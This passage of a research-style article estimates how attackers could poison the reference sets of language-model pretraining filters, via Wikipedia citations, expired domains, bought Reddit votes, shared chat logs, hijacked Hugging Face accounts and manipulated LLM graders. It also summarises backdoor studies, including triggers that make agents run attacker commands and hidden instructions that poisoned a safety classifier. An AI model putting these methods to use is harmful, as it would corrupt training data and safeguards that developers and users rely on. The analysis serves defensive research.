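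A poisoner would ignore the rule, so its value depends on whether volunteers can recognise machine-written text. Under the guidelines, style alone is not enough reason for reviewers to act, since some people naturally write like a language model, Quartz reported. Reviewers would still be able to spot text with invented references or claims that its sources don't support, but they would find careful, accurate text much harder to object to. The rule also applies only to the English edition. The German-language edition has decided on a comprehensive ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

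### Small editions with few readers to object

The Scots Wikipedia shows how much one person can write before anyone intervenes. Between 2013 and 2020, a teenager in the United States who did not speak Scots made more than 100,000 edits to it, or about 39 a day. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that the user had translated English text word by word, not always correctly. The result had English grammar with Scots words scattered through it. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, put the number of affected articles at around 27,000, and the edition has about 34,000 articles today.

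The user had started at age 12 and seems to have acted in good faith. Anyone fluent in Scots could have spotted the errors, but the edits survived for years. A Reddit user drew attention to the problem in 2020. A filter trained on a 2019 snapshot would have learned that English sentences with Scots words in them were good Scots, and might then have ranked genuine Scots web pages lower. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the poisoned share would have been thousands of times larger than the 0.01% in the earlier calculation.

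The Greenlandic edition had even fewer people to look after it. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them contributed over two decades. Other people added articles using machine translation, which often produced nonsense, and only one active administrator was left to find and delete them. Wikimedia has since closed the edition, partly out of concern that it was harming the language.

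Other small editions have similar problems. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Even if the true share were half that, it would strongly affect what a classifier learns to treat as good text. In languages like these, careless contributors have already damaged the reference source more than a deliberate attacker would need to.

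However, an attacker would gain less from poisoning a Wikipedia with few articles. Its language usually has few web pages to filter, and many developers do not filter that language separately at all. Languages with many web pages but a modest Wikipedia may be more worrying.

### Adding a citation or buying an expired domain

Meta's first LLaMA models and RedPajama-V2 both used classifiers trained on pages cited by Wikipedia. An attacker who gets their own page cited can turn the whole page into a training example. Wikipedia's rules on neutral language don't apply to cited pages, so the page can contain any amount of sales talk, as long as the volunteer who checks the citation finds some support in it for the statement in the article.

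The attacker could still need many citations. If Wikipedia cites 10 million different English pages and a developer samples 200,000 of them, the attacker would need about 1,050 cited pages to get 21 into the sample on average. Links to one little-known website from a thousand articles would be easy to spot, so the attacker would have to spread the pages across many websites or add the links over a long time.

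An attacker can avoid editing Wikipedia by buying an expired domain that its articles already cite. If a domain's holder stops paying to renew it, anyone can register it and decide what appears at its addresses. Existing citations may then lead to text the new owner wrote. If a defunct local newspaper supplied the references for hundreds of articles, buying its domain could give the new owner control over hundreds of the classifier's examples of good text. The new owner would have to change the pages before the developer, or the crawler the developer relies on, next fetched them.

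The best measurements of this risk come from a neighbouring field. Carlini and colleagues studied datasets that list web addresses, mostly of images, and leave users to download the content. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They classed a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. The table shows what share of several lists pointed to expired domains. The last dataset in the table appeared after the first version of the paper.

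| Dataset | Year of release | Share of addresses on expired domains |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% |

Older lists tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images. For most of the lists, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01%, the same share that was poisoned in the earlier example.

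The domains Wikipedia cites probably expire in a similar way, since the same rules govern them, but these percentages don't apply to them directly. Wikipedia cites many newspapers, journals and government sites, whose owners may be less likely to let a domain lapse than the owner of a small site with a few pictures. Editors can also replace dead links in Wikipedia, whereas a published list stays fixed. Many dead links are also useless to an attacker because the page is gone but the site's owner still holds the domain.

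A changed page is also weak evidence of an attack. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, five years after the dataset's release, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Most of the changed images had probably just been resized or saved in a new format. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and they found no sign of poisoning. The only match was a domain bought by a speculator, who showed an advertisement in place of every image.

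That harmless case would be a small problem for a classifier trained on cited pages. If a speculator fills an expired domain with advertisements, and a developer downloads the pages that old citations link to without checking them, the advertisements become examples of good text without anyone having planned it.

### The Pravda network's links

The best-documented case of questionable citations on Wikipedia involves the Pravda network, a group of hundreds of websites that mainly republish posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a study by researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports 1,907 links to 162 of these sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

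The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together nearly four-fifths of the total. English had 133, and French and Bashkir, a minority language in Russia, had 28 each. People had been adding the links much faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Most of the links led to a single site about Crimea that was an early part of the network.

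DFRLab takes overlapping biographies in several languages and bursts of activity in certain months as signs of coordination. But the study doesn't identify who added the links, and some of its findings are also consistent with ordinary editing. Many of the Ukrainian articles that cite the network cover Russian military losses, a subject a pro-Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to promote. An editor looking for a source on a local event could easily have cited one of these sites without knowing who ran it.

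Researchers had the same difficulty with four other pro-Kremlin outlets that the US Treasury has sanctioned, including SouthFront and NewsFront. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes a pilot study meant partly to find out whether editors had cited these outlets deliberately or carelessly.

The volume of the network's output gives more reason to suspect that it is interested in language models. ISD cites research by the American Sunlight Project suggesting that the network publishes so much partly to influence models like ChatGPT. It could be trying to plant text directly in training data or to appear in the search results that chatbots consult. Evidence on whether this works is mixed. Some studies found leading models repeating the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, while ISD found that popular models rarely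 cited the network's pages. DFRLab got four chatbots to display the network's content without a warning, but a chatbot that can search the web could do this even if its training data contained none of that content.

None of these cases shows anyone trying to influence a quality classifier. The people who added the links may have wanted to persuade readers or to support a sentence with a reference. No one has reported that the links changed what a filter kept.

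The links were probably too few to have much effect anyway. LLaMA's and RedPajama-V2's cited-page classifiers sort English text, so links in the Russian and Ukrainian editions should hardly affect them. If the English edition cites 10 million different pages, a random sample of 200,000 would include, on average, fewer than three of the 133 that lead to the network. The network's pages may also pass quality filters without the links, since they read like news, and the GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt did not give unreliable news outlets lower scores.

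## Planting text through Reddit votes, books, chat datasets and model-graded pages

Someone who plants text in Wikipedia has to get it past volunteers who read it. Reddit relies on votes for much of this screening, and people can buy votes. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that WebText, one of GPT-3's sources of good examples, took web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes). A new post starts with one point from its own author, so two more upvotes were enough.

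### What votes cost and what they change

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives a price of $0.02 per upvote. Suppose a developer draws 200,000 good examples from a collection of 8 million linked pages, roughly the size of WebText. An attacker would need about 840 pages in the collection to expect 21 in the sample, the number from the ideal-classifier calculation. Buying two upvotes for each link would cost about $34. Posting the links would be harder, because 840 links to little-known sites would require many accounts that Reddit doesn't ban.

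DCLM required a score of at least 5 for its ExplainLikeImFive answers. If 500,000 threads met its thresholds and the developers sampled 100,000, an attacker would need about 105 qualifying answers to expect 21 in the reference set. Buying four votes for each answer would cost $8.40 in total. But each answer would also have to outscore every other answer in its thread, and poisoning a real classifier would probably take more than 21 examples.

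Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, measured how a single vote affects the final score of a post or comment on the live Reddit site. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It recorded the score four days later, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, one upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and one downvote lowered it by 5%. In a parallel experiment with 96,486 comments, an upvote did not significantly raise the average score, but a downvote lowered it by 37%.

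For a low threshold such as 3 karma, the bought votes matter more than the votes they attract, since 11% of a small score is less than one point. On ExplainLikeImFive, an attacker might gain more by voting down competing answers than by voting up their own. But the experiment used comments from fast-rising posts on Reddit's front page, so votes may work differently in a quiet thread.

Posting early also helps. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental health forums on Reddit, found that the first 30% of comments on a post received more upvotes, even after allowing for the extra time they had been visible. It also suggests that bots wrote a significant number of the early comments, including some that were Reddit's automatic messages. A program that answers every new question within seconds would have an advantage in a dataset that keeps only the top-voted answer.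 Few people would vote against its answers, since *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view.

Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many it misses. Novaknown reports that Reddit asks an account to prove that a person runs it only when it already suspects that none does. Glenski and Weninger's program cast about 129,000 votes, and the researchers are certain that Reddit counted them all. They spread the votes across random posts and comments, whereas bought votes tend to favour one site or product, which makes them easier to detect.

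Until June 2014, Reddit blurred the upvote and downvote counts it displayed, as *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) describes. This defence would not have protected a dataset like WebText or DCLM, which used the score, because Reddit changed both counts by the same amount and the score stayed accurate.

### Reddit posts written for chatbots

Companies already plant text on Reddit to influence language models, though they seem to be targeting the answers chatbots give today. Moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about improving one's own body, say that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy have been covertly spamming it so that chatbots will pick up their posts, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The sellers have reason to choose Reddit because it is one of the sources chatbots cite most, according to Bloomberg's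 *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Novaknown estimates that it costs about 40 cents to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI* reports that brands plant posts and comments that pose as ordinary users' opinions, and that Reddit's own AI catches 25,000 spammy posts a day. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes Cornell University research on how such text affects research agents, programs that search the web and write answers with citations. The findings don't apply to quality classifiers, because these agents fetch pages when a user asks a question, while a classifier learns from stored copies of pages.

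A marketing campaign could still poison a reference set by accident. Planted recommendations are usually written as helpful answers to somebody's question, which is the kind of text DCLM's developers looked for. If a developer collected top-voted answers from r/biohackers today, some of the examples of good text would probably be advertisements for peptides.

This spam is too recent to have affected DCLM's classifier, or Olmo 3's, since Ettinger and colleagues cite a 2019 dataset for Olmo 3's ExplainLikeImFive examples. But Olmo 3's developers also had a language model rewrite posts and comments from academic Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the text in a later stage of training. A comment planted in one of those forums could affect the model without influencing a filter.

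### Self-published books

Anyone can publish a book online. BookCorpus, a well-known collection compiled in 2015, consisted of about 11,000 free books from Smashwords, a self-publishing site. The Pile included an enlarged version called BookCorpus2. The Pile's first quality classifier used the whole Pile as examples of good text, so self-published books probably entered a reference set at least once.

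Other book collections are harder to assess. The GPT-3 paper doesn't identify the web books that its classifier was trained on. RedPajama's books came from Project Gutenberg, which consists mostly of old works, and from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. A self-published book could get into Books3 only if a pirate library already had it.

A single book can supply many examples. Li and colleagues tested books as part of a reference set and cut them into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. At that size, a 100,000-word novel, or around 130,000 tokens, makes about 65 pieces. Suppose books supply a third of a reference set of 200,000 examples. If the books come from a collection the size of BookCorpus, an attacker could expect to place 21 pieces with four novels. With a collection of 200,000 books, placing that many would take about 63 novels.

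BookCorpus was built from free books of more than 20,000 words, criteria that barely restrict the content. A language model could now write four novels of that length in an afternoon. An attacker's main obstacle is that developers rarely compile new book collections, and DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Beam don't use books as examples of good text at all. There appears to be no documented case of anyone publishing a book to influence a filter.

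### Conversations that users share

Half of DCLM's good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5. Its developer, known as Teknium, gathered over a million examples from several sources, according to Willison's *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*. An earlier, smaller version had 242,000 entries, mostly written by GPT-4, from open datasets such as GPTeacher, WizardLM and Airoboros, according to Teknium's *OpenHermes-7B*. An outsider has few chances to add text to a dataset that its makers generate with a model.

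Collections of conversations that users share are much more open. ShareGPT was a browser extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) analysed two copies of the resulting dataset, one from April 2023 with about 52,000 conversations and one from June with about 92,000. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 from two public websites for trying out chatbots (*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, 2026).

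Compilers then combine these datasets. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a collection of over 2.3 million conversations, including those from WildChat, Chatbot Arena and Collective Cognition. If a compilation like OpenHermes 2.5 takes in shared conversations, anyone who contributed one may have written text that a quality filter later learns to treat as good. Li and colleagues sampled 100,000 OpenHermes examples without further processing. That is at most a tenth of the dataset, so an attacker would need at least 210 planted conversations to expect 21 in the sample.

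Almost anyone could contribute to WildChat, a chat dataset that Olmo 3's developers added to their reference set. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe putting two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors had to agree to the collection and publication of their conversations but didn't need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people at 204,736 IP addresses produced the 1.04 million conversations in the published dataset.

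A visitor could influence both sides of a conversation by typing text or asking the chatbot to write it. User messages averaged 296 tokens and replies averaged 441, so users wrote about 40% of the text.

A few users can also add a lot of text to the dataset. Zhao and colleagues counted copies of well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot produce forbidden content. One appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. If each copy was in a separate conversation, about 0.1% of users put the same text into nearly 0.4% of the dataset's conversations. These users were presumably trying to get the chatbot to write erotica, not to influence web filters.

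Zhao and colleagues designed their filters for problems other than poisoning. They used software to remove personal information, including names, phone numbers and web addresses, in ten languages. They also ran two toxicity detectors, which together flagged 10.5% of users' messages and 6.6% of the replies. Most of the messages one detector flagged were sexual. The software would have removed an attacker's links, but polite praise for a product would probably have passed both the privacy and toxicity checks.

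Repetition would not have stood out either. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, has 3.2 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. For its own experiment, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact duplicates and conversations already in the earlier dataset, and kept only those in English. It then discarded conversations that shared seven-word phrases with many others, which cut the number from about 1,017,000 to 248,000. If a developer skips that last step, a few hundred planted conversations built on one template would look much like the rest of the dataset.

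### Tampering with a hosted dataset

An attacker with access to the published file could change it directly, without using votes or conversations. Most of these datasets are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and whoever controls the owner's account can replace them. Adding 210 rows to a million-row file would hardly change its size, and few users would read enough of it to notice.

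An attacker could use stolen credentials to change a dataset. In December 2023, the security company Lasso reported finding more than 1,600 working Hugging Face access keys that developers had left in public code. Over 600 allowed the holder to change files, including in the accounts of some large organisations. In May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running applications, and said that intruders might have obtained some of the passwords and keys stored there. WildChat's chatbots ran on Spaces, although there is no evidence that the intruders accessed them.

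An attacker can also take over an abandoned account name. In 2025, Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that another person could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload different files at the old address. Programs that still used that address would download the new files. Unit 42 demonstrated this with models, but datasets on the site have addresses of the same form.

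Both methods work best against developers who download whatever version is newest. A developer who notices that a file has changed has little reason to suspect an attack, because legitimate datasets also change under the same name. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes, for example, that WildChat's creators have removed some users' conversations at those users' request. There is no public report of anyone tampering with a quality classifier's reference set in this way.

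### The odds that a planted page is graded

An attacker's page could influence FineWeb-Edu's classifier only if it was among the 460,000 pages that Penedo and colleagues drew at random from one crawl. They had Llama 3 grade these pages, trained the classifier on 410,000 of them, and kept the rest for testing.

A page's chance of being sampled depends on how many pages the developers drew from. Ettinger and colleagues had 38.8 billion documents left from 104 crawls after applying simple rules, or about 373 million per crawl. At that size, the chance would be 1 in 800. FineWeb's developers also removed duplicates and applied more rules, which reduced their text from 36 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. If the number of pages fell in proportion, about 155 million per crawl would remain, and the chance would be 1 in 340. These are rough estimates, because the two projects used different rules and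 crawls vary in size.

| Attacker's pages left after basic filtering | Expected number graded | Chance that at least one is graded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 12% to 26% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 to 2.9 | 71% to 95% |
| 10,000 | 12 to 30 | Over 99% |
| 100,000 | 120 to 300 | Over 99% |

An attacker with a few thousand pages in the pool would almost certainly have some of them graded, but those pages would be a tiny share of the sample. Because the sample is random, an attacker would need about 0.01% of the pool, or between 16,000 and 37,000 pages, to control 0.01% of the sample.

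The attacker also loses an advantage that other reference sources offer. Text sampled from Wikipedia or Reddit counts as good automatically, but here every sampled page gets its own grade, including the honest pages of the target class. Suppose those honest pages make up a share *m* of the pool and get an average grade of *g<sub>h</sub>*, while the attacker's pages make up a share *a* and get *g<sub>a</sub>*. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the best it can do is predict their average grade:

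$$\bar g=\frac{m\,g_h+a\,g_a}{m+a}$$

Penedo and colleagues rounded the predicted grades to whole numbers before applying the cut-off of 3, so a page needed a prediction of only about 2.5. The tea review rewritten in Wikipedia's style, which scored 2.76, would have passed under that rule. If honest pages get a 1 and planted pages a 4, the average grade exceeds 2.5 only when the planted pages outnumber the honest ones. For a class that makes up one page in 100,000, that would take about 1,600 to 3,700 planted pages.

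Even that may not be enough, because the graded sample of 410,000 pages would contain only about five honest and five planted pages from the class. The classifier could learn hardly anything about the class from so few examples. Like the sBert classifiers of Nait Saada and colleagues, it is a linear model that works from a numerical summary of the text, so it can't easily make an exception for a few pages.

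### Text that earns inflated grades

The attacker's pages also need high grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Llama 3.1 gave higher grades than human annotators, but they did not test attempts to fool the grading model.

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024), Raina, Liusie and Gales searched for short phrases that raise a language model's grade when added to the text it is grading. Phrases they found with one model also worked on others, and in some cases the grader gave the top score regardless of the rest of the text. Models that graded one text at a time were much easier to fool than models that compared two. FineWeb-Edu's grader also worked on one page at a time, so it may have the same weakness, though the paper tested other kinds of text.

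A phrase that raises a page's grade from Llama 3 won't necessarily help a page get past the filter, because Llama 3 graded only the sample. A smaller classifier trained on those grades scores the rest of the crawl, and it probably won't learn to score the phrase highly if only a handful of the graded pages contain it.

The phrase would matter more if a language model graded every page in the crawl. Li and colleagues tried such a method, AskLLM, which asks a model whether a page is suitable for training and scores the page by the probability the model gives to "yes". A phrase that raised this probability would have helped any page containing it. AskLLM scored 28.6 on the 22-task average, against 30.2 for fastText, and needed too much compute to test at a larger scale. The usual approach of grading only a sample needs less compute and also limits what an attacker can gain from such phrases.

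### The grading model and its instructions as targets

Since planted pages have so little influence on a graded sample, an attacker might prefer to change how the model grades. The instructions have a large effect. In one page of instructions, Penedo and colleagues told Llama 3 to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts. This shifted the topics of the resulting dataset, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. When they compared 50,000 pages from before and after filtering, education and history took up a larger share of the filtered text, while business, entertainment and travel took up less.

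Penedo and colleagues published those instructions, so outsiders can read them, though they can't edit a developer's copy. Outsiders can also download Llama 3 and test drafts against it in private. But the finished classifier is public too, so for an attacker who wants to get their own pages into the dataset, tailoring those pages to pass the classifier (evasion) is simpler than fooling the grading model.

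An attacker could do more by replacing the grading model, for instance by taking over an abandoned account that a developer still downloads from. The altered model could give high grades to every page of the target class, whoever wrote it. This would not help much if the class is rare, because a class that makes up one page in 100,000 would have only about five pages in the graded sample, too few for the classifier to learn from. A class that makes up 1% of the crawl would have about 4,600.

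The grading model is therefore a more valuable target for someone with a broad aim, such as favouring a political viewpoint or a style of medical advice across many websites. Several projects may also use the same model to grade their pages, so changing it could affect more than one dataset. But the model is much harder for an outsider to influence than a Reddit forum. Apart from tampering with the download, the main option would be to plant text in the model's own training data in the hope of changing how it grades pages. Nobody appears to have shown that this can change what a filter keeps.

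## What poisoning experiments show, and what this attack adds to direct planting

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a pretraining filter's reference set and measures which web pages the filter then keeps. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned other kinds of text classifier or planted text directly in a language model's training data. The planting experiments also help to show when an attacker would gain anything by altering a filter instead of planting more text.

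### A filter that favoured exam questions by accident

At least one quality classifier has favoured a narrow kind of text without anyone intending it. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, investigated why Olmo 2's training data contained more leaked benchmark questions than Olmo 1's. The researchers scored a large web corpus with four quality classifiers and compared how high each ranked text resembling benchmark questions. DCLM's classifier, which the Allen Institute for AI used to filter Olmo 2's data, ranked such text especially high. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, a leaked question among them becomes about 20 times as common in the filtered data. The classifier the Gaperon team trained for its own models did not significantly favour benchmark questions.

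The reference sets probably explain part of the difference, since DCLM's good examples are instructions and answers to questions, which closely resemble benchmark questions. But the classifiers also differed in design. DCLM's entire reference set was in this style, whereas a poisoner might control 1% of a reference set.

### Poisoned spam filters

Researchers have long known that poisoning a small share of the training data can ruin a text classifier. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) summarised the method as loading spam with huge dictionaries. Once the filter had trained on these messages, it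 treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail. A more focused version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving particular messages.

As in reference poisoning, the attackers did not need to tamper with labels, because their messages were automatically labeled as spam. But the dictionary attack would probably achieve little against a quality filter that keeps the top 10% of pages, since a dictionary in the reference set would raise nearly all scores and hardly change the ranking. A spam filter compares each message's score with a fixed threshold, so a general shift in scores changes what it blocks.

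The focused attack is closer to what a reference poisoner would want, because it changes the outcome for only a few texts. But 1% of a 10,000-message mailbox is 100 emails, which anyone can send, while 1% of DCLM's reference set is 2,000 documents. The attacker also depends on the developer's random sampling to select those documents.

### Poisoned safety classifiers

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a much larger classifier that blocks jailbreaks. Developers have to update such classifiers whenever someone invents a new jailbreak. In the Rapid Response method, which Anthropic uses in its safeguards, a language model writes variations of the new jailbreak, and the developer trains the classifier on them as unsafe examples. Huang and colleagues hid instructions inside a jailbreak. The language model followed them and wrote harmless prompts of the attacker's choosing,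 which then entered the training set labeled as unsafe.

The classifier was Llama Guard 4, a neural network with 12 billion parameters. Half of its 6,000 training samples were synthetic jailbreaks, and half were ordinary queries from WildChat. With 18 poisoned jailbreaks, the attacker could control up to 1% of the samples. The table shows what happened when the poison targeted exam questions in one particular format. JSON, HTML and YAML are ways of laying out text for computer programs.

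| Format targeted | Harmless questions flagged in that format | Harmless questions flagged in the other formats |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 100% | 0% to 23% |
| JSON | 100% | 0.1% to 8% |
| HTML | 100% | Under 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | Under 0.3% |
| Plain text | 91% | 0% to 2% |

Without poison, the classifier flagged almost none of these questions. The attack also worked, somewhat less precisely, on subjects and names. Averaged over five subjects, the poisoned classifiers flagged 78% of harmless questions on the targeted subject and 4.7% on others. The rate for the targeted subject ranged from 47% for biology to 98% for law. When the poison targeted the name "ChatGPT", the classifier flagged 95% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT and under 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini.

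A few dozen examples were probably enough because the classifier had seen so few counterexamples. Exam questions written in YAML must be very rare among 3,000 ordinary chats, so nearly every such question in the training set was labeled "unsafe". The estimate of 21 planted documents for an ideal quality classifier depends on the same kind of imbalance. The result also fits Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, which suggest that larger models learn narrow exceptions more easily.

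With 1% poison and no particular target, Huang and colleagues made a safety classifier flag up to 88% of general harmless queries, which doesn't fit the expectation that a broad attack needs a large poisoned share. But a safety classifier, like a spam filter, has a fixed threshold, so an attack can succeed by raising every score, which would not work against a filter that keeps the top-scoring tenth.

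Huang and colleagues also made the classifier miss real jailbreaks, again by adding only unsafe examples. They took harmless prompts that mentioned, for instance, Harry Potter, removed the mentions, and got the edited prompts into the training set labelled as unsafe. The classifier then treated Harry Potter as a sign of safety, and adding the theme to harmful prompts let up to 96% of them through. With an ideal quality classifier, planted text can't single out a class of good pages for removal, but with a real one it might. If the reference set contained many planted documents that resembled a class of pages but lacked one feature, the classifier might penalise genuine pages that have it. Nobody appears to have tried this on a quality filter.

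Most quality classifiers should be harder to poison narrowly than Llama Guard. Linear models such as fastText and FineWeb-Edu's classifier can't easily learn exceptions, and they train on hundreds of thousands of documents, compared with 6,000 for Llama Guard.

### What planted text does once a model trains on it

The evidence for direct planting is much stronger. Most experiments involve a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many planted documents a backdoor requires. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

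The backdoor worked in models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and only 0.00016% of the largest models'. An attacker therefore doesn't need a filter to accept most of their pages, since a filter that rejects 99% of 25,000 planted pages still lets 250 through.

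It is less clear whether such backdoors last. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens and then trained the models as assistants. Three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after that training. One made the models write gibberish after a trigger, another made them repeat confidential instructions after a trigger, and a third made them favour a chosen product or false claim without a trigger. The fourth, meant to stop the models from refusing harmful requests, did not survive the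 training. The gibberish attack also worked with only 0.001% of the tokens poisoned.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) extended this to agents that run commands on a user's computer. Some of the planted documents, written like routine technical notes, stated that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. These documents made up 0.1% of the training text. An agent with 4 billion parameters was given 32 attempts at each test prompt containing such a path, and it produced the command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts. When the planted documents showed sample conversations instead, the figure was only 3.2%. With a rarer trigger, the success rate in single training runs was 20% when planted documents made up 0.1% of the training text, and 1.4% when they made up 0.0005% (2,500 documents).

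In all of these experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. Hu and colleagues, for instance, added theirs to FineWeb after its developers had filtered it. The results therefore show what planted text can do once it is in the training data, but not how much of it a filter would remove. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect filters to catch some of the gibberish but miss most of the fluent text, including planted claims about products.

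### How little the classifier obstructs planted comments

Graf and colleagues provide the best figures for comparing the two kinds of attack, because they separately measured each stage between a web page and Olmo 3's training data. They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for comment sections, replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, and ran the copies through the pipeline. The planted comments praised one brand over another and averaged 37.5 words.

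The table applies their rates to an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data and tries pages at random.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 187,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,360 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,570 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,320 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 530 |
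| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Together, these rates give the 0.13% chance of success mentioned earlier. If the quality classifier accepted everything, the attacker would need about 88,000 attempts instead of 187,000, so the yield would only about double. The simple rules are a larger obstacle, and reference poisoning doesn't affect them.

An attacker could skip pages without comments, which would reduce the work to about 6,300 planted comments, or 3,000 if the classifier accepted everything. The attacker would still be unable to post on some of those sites. In a separate count of comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account.

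Altering the classifier would be a poor way to save 3,300 comments. Pages with comments cover every subject, so a few planted examples couldn't promote them as they could a narrow class. If these pages make up 3.4% of those that reach the classifier, and it keeps about half of everything it scores, the condition for an ideal classifier requires poisoning up to 6.8% of the reference set, or 13,600 of 200,000 documents. The true number could be much lower, since about half of these pages already pass, but posting more comments looks easier either way.

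Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier ones had passed, but survival did not rise significantly. This is probably because a page's own text affects its score far more than a short comment does. The same would be true with a poisoned classifier that favoured the comment's vocabulary.

The cut-off can also be very low. One page with a planted comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored only 0.003, but the cut-off for its topic was about 0.00001. Since such a page already passes, the benefit of a higher score would come from repetition. Olmo 3 repeats its highest-scoring pages up to seven times, which the calculation above leaves out.

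Some obstacles lie outside the classifier. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because browsers normally load advertisements only after opening the page, so an attacker who bought advertisements would gain nothing from a poisoned filter. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, planted claims about brands survived in 65.3% of documents, but random characters of the kind used in gibberish attacks survived in only 1.2%.

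### Fluent text often passes, and nonsense rarely does

Opponents of AI have carried out something close to a field trial of direct planting. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that supplies websites with faulty text and code to show to AI companies' crawlers. Much of the text looks like technical documentation. The researchers checked 158 of the text documents by hand and found false facts, faulty logic or other errors in 70%.

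DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its cut-off, compared with only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. Someone who plants text like this therefore has little need to alter the classifier.

But DCLM's complete pipeline kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text. Most of the losses came from a rule that requires most words on a page to contain a letter. This rule removes genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. Even a thoroughly poisoned classifier could not have restored the pages it removed. FineWeb's pipeline, which uses rules but no learned quality classifier, kept 13% of the text.

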